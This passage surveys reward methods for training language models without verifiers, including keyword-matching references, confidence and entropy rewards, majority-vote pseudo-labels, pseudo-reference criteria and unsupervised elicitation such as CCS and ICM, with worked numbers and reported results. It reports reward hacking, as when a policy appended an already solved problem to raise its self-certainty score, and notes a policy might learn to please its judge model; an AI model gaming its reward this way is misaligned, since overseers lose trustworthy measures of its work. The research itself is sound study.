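RLVRR scores each key point by the fraction of the reference's keywords that a response mentions in order. If the reference explains the origin of life with "vents", "proton gradient" and "membranes", a response that mentions only "vents" and then "membranes" scores 2/3 on that point. The wording between keywords doesn't affect this score. Small programs check properties of style, such as length and formatting, and the total reward averages content and style. Each prompt has up to three references, and RLVRR takes the best match for each key point, so a response needn't follow any one reference throughout.

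Jiang and colleagues tested RLVRR on open-ended instructions, where the Meta comparison had found no advantage over fine-tuning. Averaged over five benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 31.1 with RLVRR, 27.5 with RLPR and 26.7 with fine-tuning on the same 10,000 prompts. Rewarding word overlap with the reference, as measured by BLEU, gave only 23.8, so overlap alone is a poor target. Fine-tuning on ten times as many examples reached 30.5, still slightly below RLVRR. These results don't conflict with Meta's, because the benchmarks measure response quality and the Meta study measured perplexity. RLVRR frees the model from one author's phrasing, but it still relies on the judgement of GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the references and chose the key points.

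*DARL* (2026) addresses the same weakness by encouraging diverse answers within verifier-free training. A developer can also use a verifier where one works and likelihood elsewhere. Tang and colleagues made this choice for each prompt, applying JEPO only when the verifier accepted none of the sampled answers. The combined method scored about the same as the verifier-trained model when the verifier graded the answers, and slightly higher when a language model also judged the answers the verifier had rejected.

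None of this helps when the text is wrong. If the stored answer to the sum is 16,112, the model might give that answer a probability of 0.9 after a chain with an error that leads to it, and 0.001 after a chain with correct arithmetic. Every variant of the reward then scores the chain with the error higher. The answer term of the plain log-probability also trains the model at full strength to write 16,112 after the correct working, while VeriFree multiplies that term by the answer's probability, here 0.001.

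How much an error in the training text matters depends on the kind of error. A misprint is hard to reach by reasoning, so usually none of the sampled chains will lead to it. A model trained with VeriFree then learns almost nothing from that prompt, and for the other variants the misprint is one bad example among thousands. When many authors share a mistake, the training data also contains the reasoning behind it, and a model can increase its reward by learning to reproduce that reasoning. For example, a model trained on the literature about the origin of life is rewarded for predicting what researchers in that field write next. If most of them favour the wrong answer, chains of thought that reach the same answer will get the highest reward.

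## Confidence and agreement as rewards

A developer who has no text to imitate can still compute a reward from the model's own probabilities and samples, using only prompts. The researchers who proposed these rewards in 2025 argued that a model can be more confident, or more consistent, when it is right, even if most of its answers are wrong. They were responding to the objection that the method looks circular, because a model that could pick out its own correct answers would hardly seem to need training.

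### Why sure or repeated answers are more often right

An arithmetic problem has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 417 × 38 + 256 right in 40% of its attempts and spreads the other 60% evenly over six wrong answers. Any single attempt will probably be wrong, but in 64 attempts the correct answer will appear about 26 times and each wrong answer about six times, so the most common answer is almost certainly correct. Rewarding that answer is nearly as good as using an answer key, and after enough training the model should get the problem right on the first attempt.

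The argument for confidence is similar. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a student in an exam who has no outside help and revises an answer until confident in it. The paper acknowledges that confidence doesn't guarantee correctness, but argues that without feedback it is often the only guide. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) adds that language models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar tasks. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a model has already learned to reason in pretraining, further training only has to draw that ability out, and answers that agree with one another are more likely to come from sound reasoning.

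Researchers who used confidence or agreement as a reward found evidence linking it to accuracy. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence over the last few tokens of a response, around the final answer, correlated best with accuracy, while confidence over the early tokens barely correlated. In Zhang and colleagues' main training run, disagreement among the samples fell as accuracy on the training problems rose.

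According to Yang and colleagues, for confidence rewards to help, confidence must match correctness and the starting model must already give good solutions a useful share of its probability. For a vote to work reliably, the correct answer must also be more likely than any other single answer. If the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote among 64 attempts picks the wrong answer about four times in five, and adding more attempts makes that error more likely.

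### Measures of confidence

*No Free Lunch* (2025) describes the methods in this family as reward design, since they leave the learning algorithm largely unchanged. Let $p_t$ be the model's next-token distribution at position $t$ of a response $y$ with $T$ tokens, and let $U$ be the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$ is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely.

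| Reward | Method | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Intuitor | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U \parallel p_t)$ | Ruling out most tokens at each step |
| Negative token entropy | EM-RL, RENT | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | One clear next token at each step |
| Sequence log-probability | EM-RL | $\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | Probable tokens and short responses |
| Sequence probability | RLSC | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | The single most probable response |

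Zhao and colleagues introduced Intuitor and call the general approach reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF). Prabhudesai and colleagues introduced RENT. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EM-RL, which has one version based on entropy and one based on log-probability.

He and colleagues treat self-certainty and negative entropy as doing much the same job, but the two can disagree. Take a vocabulary of four tokens. With probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 and the self-certainty is 2.08. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.4998, 0.0001 and 0.0001, the entropy is 0.70 and the self-certainty is 3.57. By entropy, the model is much more confident in the first case. By self-certainty it is more confident in the second, even though it is close to tossing a coin between two tokens.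 The formula for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens explains why:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \parallel p) = -\log V - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v} \log p(v).$$

This average weights every token equally, however unlikely the token is. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more, so self-certainty mostly measures how little probability the model gives to tokens it would almost never write.

Sequence log-probability depends only on the tokens the model samples. In the first case, sampling a token with probability 0.01 lowers the reward by 4.6, whereas the entropy is 0.17 whichever token the model samples. The two rewards have the same average, because the expected log-probability of a sampled response is the negative entropy of the model's distribution over responses.

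These rewards also treat length differently, depending on whether the formula adds or averages. Yang and colleagues give the log-probability reward as a sum, so every extra token lowers it. At a probability of 0.9 per token, a response of 200 tokens scores −21 and one of 400 tokens scores −42. The version from He and colleagues divides by the length, so both responses score −0.11. RLSC uses the product of the token probabilities, which favors short responses far more strongly, scoring the same two responses 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. Nearly all the credit in a group then goes to one response, as it does when the reward is the plain probability of a long reference text.

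Dividing by length creates a different loophole, because a model can raise its average by adding text that it finds easy. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they used a frozen copy of the starting model to compute self-certainty. Around the hundredth update, the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current model computed the score, and they conclude that a reward that changes with the policy is harder to exploit. Performance also collapsed when they optimised self-certainty directly as a loss, without the policy gradient.

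### Votes and shares of the vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned agreement into a reward. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the same questions that it will have to answer, without seeing their answers. For each question, a program samples $G$ responses, extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each, and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label $\hat a$. The majority-vote reward is

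$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat a, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A response can win with less than half of the votes, so "plurality" would be the more accurate word.

EMPO (Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization), by Zhang and colleagues, gives partial credit. It clusters the sampled responses by meaning and rewards each response with its cluster's share of the samples, $r_i = |C(y_i)|/G$, where $C(y_i)$ is the cluster containing response $y_i$ and $G$ is the number of samples.

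Suppose a model attempts the sum eight times. Five attempts give 16,102, two give 16,112, and one gives 15,846, the product before adding 256.

| Final answer | Attempts | Vote reward | Advantage | EMPO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,102 | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | 0.625 | +0.76 |
| 16,112 | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | 0.25 | −1.07 |
| 15,846 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | 0.125 | −1.68 |

For the vote, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. A verifier with the correct answer would have produced the same numbers, so on this prompt the model learns the same thing either way. If five attempts had ended in 16,112 and two in 16,102, the two answers would swap advantages and training would push the model towards the wrong one.

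*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that majority voting discards every answer except the most common one, which is often wrong on hard problems. EMPO keeps more of the distribution. In the example, it penalises the answer 16,112 less than the answer 15,846. However, a correct answer that few samples reach still gets a below-average reward because its cluster is small.

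Zhang and colleagues therefore train only on prompts whose semantic entropy, the entropy of the cluster shares, falls between two thresholds. This entropy is 0 when all eight attempts agree, 0.90 in the example, and 2.08 when all eight differ. They skip prompts above the upper threshold because widely scattered answers are likely to be unreliable, and prompts below the lower one because further training on answers that already agree risks overconfidence.

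Zuo and colleagues argue that even a wrong vote often produces correct rewards. Suppose the eight attempts include 16,112 twice, the correct answer once, and five other wrong answers once each. The pseudo-label, 16,112, is wrong, but the five other wrong answers still correctly get a reward of 0, so five of the eight rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, the pseudo-label was right for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were right. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of them.

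Even when 92% of the rewards are correct, every positive advantage on a question with a wrong label goes to a wrong answer. In the example, the two copies of the wrong pseudo-label get an advantage of +1.73 and the one correct response gets −0.58. The scattered answers limit the damage, but any benefit has to come from other questions or from changes in how the model responds in general. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still lists the lack of a formal framework for when these labels are reliable as an obstacle to designing such methods.

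### The gains reported in 2025

The table shows the first results as accuracy in percent. The last column gives the accuracy of the same model trained with reference answers, where the researchers reported it.

| Method and model | Training questions | Test | Before | After | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | Same questions | 12.9 | 40.2 | – |
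| TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | Same questions | 46.7 | 83.4 | – |
| RENT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | Same questions | 11.0 | 27.0 | – |
| EMPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20,000 mathematics problems | Average of five tests | 30.7 | 48.1 | 46.8 |
| Intuitor, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | MATH-500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Intuitor, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

TTRL's MATH-500 accuracy followed nearly the same curve as that of a model trained on the test's real answers. After training, the model's average single response was more accurate than the starting model's majority vote, which might seem to be the upper limit for a model trained on its own majority answers. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to recomputing the labels throughout training, so that they become more accurate as the model improves. The method also worked on models other than Qwen, though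 the gains were usually smaller. On AIME 2024, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, but Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero.

Agarwal and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with EM-RL matched or outperformed models trained with GRPO and RLOO, a related algorithm, on 60,000 labelled examples. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), EM-RL samples several responses per prompt and uses REINFORCE, a basic form of the policy gradient. The conference version of *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports somewhat higher figures for EMPO than those in the table, with a rise from 33.7% to 51.6%.

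Intuitor's result in programming is the most surprising, because the model trained only on mathematics. Neither training with reference answers on the same problems nor majority voting improved programming. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to self-certainty scoring the whole response, which encourages the model to write reasoning that it can follow, whereas the other rewards depend only on the final answer. The gains came very early. After ten updates, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% on MATH-500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, slightly above its final scores of 61.2% and 79.2%.

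Researchers later disputed what these 2025 results mean, in part because even random rewards raised some Qwen models' scores. There are also reasons for caution in the original papers. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so TTRL's gain of 27 points is about eight problems. Starting scores depend heavily on the test set-up. Zuo and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 46.7% on MATH-500 before training, while Prabhudesai and colleagues measured it at 65.2%. The scores after training were 83.4% and 82.7%, so the gain was about 37 points in one paper and 18 in the other.

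Some of the gain comes from learning to present an answer. As a comparison, Prabhudesai and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for putting its answer in the expected format, and its MATH-500 score rose from 65.2% to 74.9%. Rewarding confidence added another eight points. In the TTRL paper, a smaller Qwen model at first did worse on the easiest MATH-500 problems (25.9%) than on those of medium difficulty (36.3%), so it was probably failing the easy ones for some reason other than the mathematics. It wrote over 2,300 tokens for each easy problem before training. Afterward it wrote about 620 and got 71.2% of them right.

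Another worry is that Qwen models may have seen the test problems during pretraining. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* addresses this by pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on text with the test material removed. About ten gradient steps of entropy minimisation on a single unlabelled problem still substantially improved the model's mathematics, logic and programming, so memorised test answers are unlikely to explain all of the gains. The result also suggests that the model already had most of the ability, since ten steps on one problem can't teach it much mathematics.

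### Free-form answers

EMPO's clusters extend agreement to some answers that a program can't compare word for word. Two answers go in the same cluster if each implies the other. For questions outside mathematics, Zhang and colleagues used a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters to decide this. That model doesn't assess whether an answer is correct, but it makes the reward depend partly on a model other than the one being trained.

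They trained Qwen2.5 base models on 18,000 questions from physics, economics, social science and other fields. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 32.1% to 50.1%, while GRPO with reference answers reached 54.5%. However, the base model scored 46.8% without further training when its prompt included five worked examples. The 14-billion-parameter model improved more over that baseline, from 51.4% to 58.8%, while the 3-billion-parameter model ended slightly below it, at 34.1% compared with 35.3%. For the two smaller models, adding examples to the prompt therefore produced much of the improvement without further training.

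These questions still had short final answers to compare. If a model writes eight stories about two brothers selling their father's boat, no two will have the same meaning. EMPO would give each story a reward of 1/8 and an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing.

### Combining samples into a pseudo-reference

In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) merge several samples into one new response, the *pseudo-reference*, and reward each sample for resembling it. This method involves no counting.

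1. The current policy writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the eight responses and writes a single response that reconciles them. It doesn't see the prompt, which helps to stop it from simply answering the question afresh.
3. If a program can compare final answers, each response whose answer matches the pseudo-reference's gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
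4. If no program can do this, the frozen copy turns the pseudo-reference into at least five yes-or-no criteria. A judge model checks every response against each one.
5. GRPO updates the policy, and the frozen copy stays as it was.

For $n$ criteria $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the reward in step 4 is the fraction that the response meets:

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge finds that } y \text{ meets } c_j\big].$$

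In Jayalath and colleagues' example, a user asks about mild high blood pressure. The criteria include suggesting changes to diet and exercise, recommending a visit to a doctor, and not giving a definite diagnosis. A response that meets four of the five criteria gets 0.8. The hope is that a judge can check narrow criteria like these more reliably than it can rate a whole response. If a criterion for the story about the boat were that the brothers quarrel over the price, a good story without a quarrel would lose marks.

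They tested the method on HealthBench and MATH-500. HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, of which they held out 500 for testing, and is scored using physicians' criteria. For MATH-500, the model trained on the test questions without their answers. Each cell below gives the scores of the starting model, its combined answers without any training, and the trained model answering once, in that order.

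| Model | HealthBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 35 / 39 / 43 | 70 / 74 / 78 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 39 / 42 / 43 | 78 / 81 / 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 / 32 / 38 | 42 / 52 / 56 |

The trained models matched or beat the combined answers while writing one response instead of nine. On HealthBench, training with the model's own criteria as the reward worked about as well as training with physicians' criteria for Qwen and Llama, and better for Gemma (43 against 39). Llama scored 38 with its own criteria, but only 18 when the judge was asked directly whether a response matched the pseudo-reference. The combining step also helped, since Llama scored 34 when the criteria were written from the question alone.

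On MATH-500, Qwen's combined answer differed from the majority answer on 4.8% of questions, and it was correct on 86% of those. Gemma's differed on 7.4% and was correct on 82% of those. On about 1% of questions, the combined answer was correct although all eight samples were wrong, which a majority vote cannot achieve. In one such case, the samples had made different arithmetic errors in the same calculation, and the frozen copy kept the correct steps.

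If those rates are right, combining should beat voting by at least 3.5 points for Qwen and 4.7 for Gemma, because when the two answers differ, the majority answer can be correct only if the combined one is wrong. In a comparison without training, combining led by five points for Qwen, one for Gemma and none for Llama. When Jayalath and colleagues trained Llama with each method, combining reached 56% and voting 53%, each with a standard error of two points. So for some models, voting does nearly as well on problems whose answers can be tallied.

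The same comparison counts against using sequence probability as a sign of quality. For all three models, choosing the response with the lowest perplexity scored about two points lower than choosing one at random, while the majority vote scored two to eleven points higher. Each two-point difference is within the noise, but there is no sign that the most probable response was the best.

The free-form results also depend on GPT-4o, a much stronger model that judged the responses during training, so the HealthBench reward was partly external. GPT-4o also applied the physicians' criteria in the final test, so the policy could have scored higher there by learning to produce responses that GPT-4o rates well. In a smaller check with open judge models, the HealthBench score was 54 when a 70-billion-parameter Llama judged the responses during training, and 48 when the 8-billion-parameter Llama judged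 its own.

Learning slows as the samples become more alike. By the end of training, combining eight responses from the trained policy gave little improvement over a single response, so the pseudo-reference provided almost no further training signal.

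## Finding labels that fit together

Confidence rewards and majority votes score each prompt separately, so neither can catch an error that a model makes every time. Suppose all eight attempts at 417 × 38 + 256 give the same wrong answer, 16,112. The same model may also label 417 × 38 = 15,846 and 15,846 + 256 = 16,102 as true, which contradicts its answer. A method that compares answers to different questions could find the conflict.

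Several methods therefore look for the set of labels that fits together best. There are two reasons to expect that set to be true. First, telling true statements from false ones helps a model predict text about arithmetic, geography or medicine, so pretraining may produce an internal representation of truth even in a model whose outputs repeat common misconceptions. Second, true statements never contradict one another, while a false one will often conflict with something the model gets right. For example, nobody can look up how life began, but a model can judge many claims about ocean chemistry, rocks and cell membranes, and the correct explanation must be compatible with all the claims that are true.

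### A statement and its negation

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method based on the simplest such relation, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. CCS uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes while processing a text, and disregards what the model writes.

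1. Turn each yes-no question into two statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No".
2. Record the model's hidden state for each statement. Subtract the average over all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" state, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two groups would be their last word.
3. Pass each result through a probe, a small linear classifier that outputs a probability that the statement is true. Call these probabilities $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No".
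4. Adjust the probe, but not the language model, to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

$$L = \underbrace{\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term is zero when at least one of them is zero. Each term alone has a useless solution, as the first two rows show.

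| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe trained with only the consistency term could output 0.5 for everything, and one trained with only the confidence term could call every statement false. Together, the two terms push the probe to pick one statement from each pair as true.

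The last two rows have the same loss, so CCS can sort statements into two groups but can't tell which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the higher accuracy, so a score can't fall below 50%. This method uses the reference answers to make one choice per test. They also describe a way to make the choice without labels, using conjunctions.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right on 71.2% of questions. The models' own outputs, adjusted so that each answer came up half the time, were right on 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. When the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unusual format may have caused the drop, since prompts that began with correct answers had a similar effect,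 so the result isn't clear evidence that the model represented the truth while writing something else.

Burns and colleagues also found that truth was easy to locate. A probe trained on one dataset usually worked on others, and a single contrast pair was sometimes enough to train it. Classifying answers using only the direction in which the differences between paired hidden states varied most gave 70.1% accuracy. They conclude that truth is a salient feature, meaning that the model represents it strongly.

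Truth isn't the only salient feature, though. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) argues that many other features satisfy the same conditions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that the most salient feature left after step 2 need not be knowledge. Consistency under negation is a weak requirement, because picking one statement from each pair at random as the true one satisfies it perfectly.

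### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* adds a much stronger requirement, that the model should be able to predict each label from all the others. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with $N$ unlabelled claims $x_i$ and looks for a label $y_i$ for each, usually "True" or "False". If $D$ is the whole set of labelled claims, its *mutual predictability* is

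$$P_\theta(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big).$$

To compute one term, a program puts the other $N - 1$ claims and their labels in the prompt, adds claim $i$, and records the probability the model gives to claim $i$'s label. The sum is high when the labels follow a single pattern the model can recognise, such as "True" for correct arithmetic.

An even simpler pattern is to give every claim the same label. After a long run of "True", a language model will predict another "True" almost regardless of the claim. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty for contradictions:

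$$U(D) = \alpha\, P_\theta(D) - I(D), \qquad I(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j),$$

where $c$ is 1 if two labelled claims contradict each other and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of predictability relative to logic.

Consider four claims:

1. 16,102 is a better answer to 417 × 38 + 256 than 16,112.
2. 16,112 is a better answer to 417 × 38 + 256 than 16,102.
3. 391 is a better answer to 23 × 17 than 381.
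4. 381 is a better answer to 23 × 17 than 391.

Claims 1 and 3 are true. Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, nor can claims 3 and 4. The probabilities in the table are invented, but they follow the pattern you would expect from a model that is fairly good at arithmetic. For simplicity, all four labels in each row have the same probability, and $\alpha = 1$.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | $P_\theta(D)$ | $I(D)$ | $U(D)$ |
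|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.85 | −0.65 | 0 | −0.65 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |

Labelling everything "True" gives the best predictability, but it creates two contradictory pairs. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the penalty is 4, which puts this labelling well behind the correct one.

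The third row shows what ICM adds to CCS. Reversing every correct label creates no contradiction, so a test based on logic alone can't distinguish the reversed set from the correct one. A model can infer the reversal from the other labels, but it assigns "True" a lower probability for bad arithmetic than for good arithmetic, so the correct set scores higher under ICM.

The result depends on the size of the penalty. The experiments usually began with $\alpha = 50$, and sometimes used 20 or 30 to speed up the search. At 50, the all-"True" labels would score higher in this small example, at −14.3 against −32.5. In the experiments, maximising $U$ left many contradictions among the labels, so the search also repairs contradictions directly.

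### The search

With 2,560 claims there are $2^{2560}$ possible sets of labels, far too many to score. ICM builds up one good set step by step:

1. Label a few random claims at random, typically eight, and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick another claim. It may already have a label, so the search can revisit earlier mistakes. Unlabelled claims that could contradict a labelled one get priority.
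3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of all the current labels.
4. Look for contradictions. For a contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of labels and keep the best one if it raises $U$.
5. Compare the new score with the old one. If it has risen, keep the changes. If it has changed by some $\Delta \le 0$, keep them with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$. Then return to step 2.

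Suppose "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" are both currently labeled true, and the model labels a new claim, "5 + 5 = 10", true. Only one of the two claims about 5 + 5 can be true. Step 4 tries the alternatives and can change the old label, so an earlier mistake doesn't force a correct new claim to be labeled false.

Step 5 borrows from simulated annealing, a search technique that sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a dead end. The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls during the search. At the start, the search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5, but after a thousand steps the chance is only about 2%.

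Starting the search with eight random labels is a compromise between labeling no claims and labeling all of them. With no labels in the prompt, the model performs close to chance because it lacks the context to understand the task. If all the claims start with random labels, the search often gets stuck. Eight labels show the model what the task looks like, and the search can correct them later. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one dataset fell only moderately.

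The search typically takes two to four steps per claim. A developer can then fine-tune the model on the finished labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

### Results against true and human labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tested ICM on three datasets, each turned into a two-way choice. In GSM8K-verification, the task is to judge whether a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem is correct, including its intermediate steps. In TruthfulQA, it is to judge whether an answer is true, on questions chosen because people often get them wrong. In Alpaca, it is to judge which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. Each dataset had between 2,000 and 2,600 training examples. The models were Llama 3.1 base models, which had no post-training, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K-verification and 70 billion for the other two datasets.

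The table gives test accuracy in percent. The CCS column reports accuracy at the best layer, using the better of the two directions. The next two columns show the same Llama models after fine-tuning on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model, and on labels from ICM. The last column shows accuracy after fine-tuning on the dataset's own labels.

| Task | CCS | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels | Dataset labels |
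|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Author gender | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 |

The TruthfulQA result is the best evidence for the idea that truth is the most coherent pattern. A model could also predict labels from what people commonly say, but on these questions that often leads to the wrong answer. Training on ICM's labels still raised accuracy from around 60% to 90.9%, about a point below training on the true labels. The dataset has been public since 2021, so the model may have seen its answers in pretraining. The researchers reply that accuracy before training was close to chance on all three benchmarks, and that they had changed the format of the questions.

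On Alpaca, ICM did better than human labels. Each human training label came from one person, whereas the test labels came from a majority vote of four, so part of ICM's advantage may come from avoiding one person's lapses and quirks. The contradiction penalty was essential on this task, because without it the search nearly always ended up giving every example the same label. On TruthfulQA, removing the penalty made the results only moderately worse. The rule was weaker there anyway, because it only ruled out labelling two different answers to the same question "True", so labelling everything "False" would not break it.

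People do poorly at the author-gender task, in which the model sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and has to choose the one more likely to be by the man. Five annotators chose correctly on 60% of a sample of 100 test pairs, barely better than guessing. ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on the true answers. The model did much worse when its prompt contained the annotators' labels as examples. The question of how life began also has a correct answer that people can't reliably supply, but it is only partly comparable. Many blog posts reveal their author's gender, so pretraining gave the model plenty of evidence for this task.

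In a further experiment, the researchers randomly flipped some of the correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Training on ICM's labels still gave clearly better results, so accuracy is not the only thing that makes labels useful for training. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, agree better with the model's own understanding of the task, which may make even a mistaken label easy to learn from.

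In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later compared ICM with simpler methods on the same datasets to find out which parts of ICM matter.

### Training an assistant

The researchers then tried ICM on data used to train a commercial assistant, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took nearly 400,000 comparisons between responses and discarded the human labels. ICM labelled 6,000 of the comparisons according to which response was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers trained a first reward model on those 6,000, used it to label the rest, and trained a final reward model on the whole set. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better response, the final model scored 75.0%, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the human labels.

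Each reward model then provided the rewards for training an assistant over 20,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. A separate Anthropic reward model rated the assistant trained without human labels higher in 60% of head-to-head comparisons. Both assistants did far worse than the public version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training and won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

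A later version of the paper reports a larger run with Claude 4 Sonnet and 250,000 episodes for each assistant. Some examples in the production data were thousands of tokens long, so the other labelled examples wouldn't fit in the prompt. The researchers therefore split the data into groups and relabelled each group using a model fine-tuned on all the others. Where two labels contradicted each other, they kept the one the model was more confident about and changed the other to match.

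This time the two assistants performed equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and coding. It also reached the same chat scores about 2.5 times as quickly. The researchers suspect that the human labels were better for mathematics and code, where a careful annotator can establish that a response is wrong.

A comparison of reward models supports this. With Claude 4 Sonnet and about 5,000 examples, the reward model trained on human labels did better on average than the one trained on ICM labels. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, most of the reward models were close to chance, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The human labels apparently contained something that ICM could not get out of the language model. However, the reward model trained on 5,000 ICM labels beat one trained on only 512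 human labels by 6%.

In all of these experiments, people still chose the examples and wrote the question. Wen, Ankner and colleagues say in their summary of the work, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, that ICM doesn't remove the need for a task description or a set of written principles, because the method gives developers limited control over what the model becomes.

### Poems about the sun

The researchers also designed a task that ICM should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one poem used the word "sun", and always counted that poem as the better one. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

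The score does not rule out the sun labels. They contain no contradictions, and a model might well pick up the pattern from enough labelled examples. But nothing steered the search towards them, because a model that has read a great deal about poetry associates "better" with other qualities. ICM can find a concept only if the description given to the model makes that concept salient to it.

Elicitation should behave this way, and failing to guess a private whim is not a fault in the method. The same limit is more serious for a new scientific theory. If the evidence supports an account of the origin of life that few authors have considered, that account may be no more salient to the model than a preference for the sun. The voting claim has the opposite problem, because a model trained on political writing has several salient, coherent patterns to choose from, and none of them is the truth.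 *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies ICM to moral judgements. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests techniques of this kind under harder conditions and finds that none reliably performs well.

### Coherence as a short description

ICM's results don't explain why the most coherent labels should be correct. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation based on compression. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, one for each question, as

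$$\chi(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}) = \log_2 P(a_1, \dots, a_n),$$

where $P$ is the pretrained model's prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before any further training. Each answer is conditioned on the earlier ones, whereas ICM conditions each label on all the others, so the two scores are close relatives but not identical. In theory the order of the questions makes no difference. For real language models this is only approximately true.

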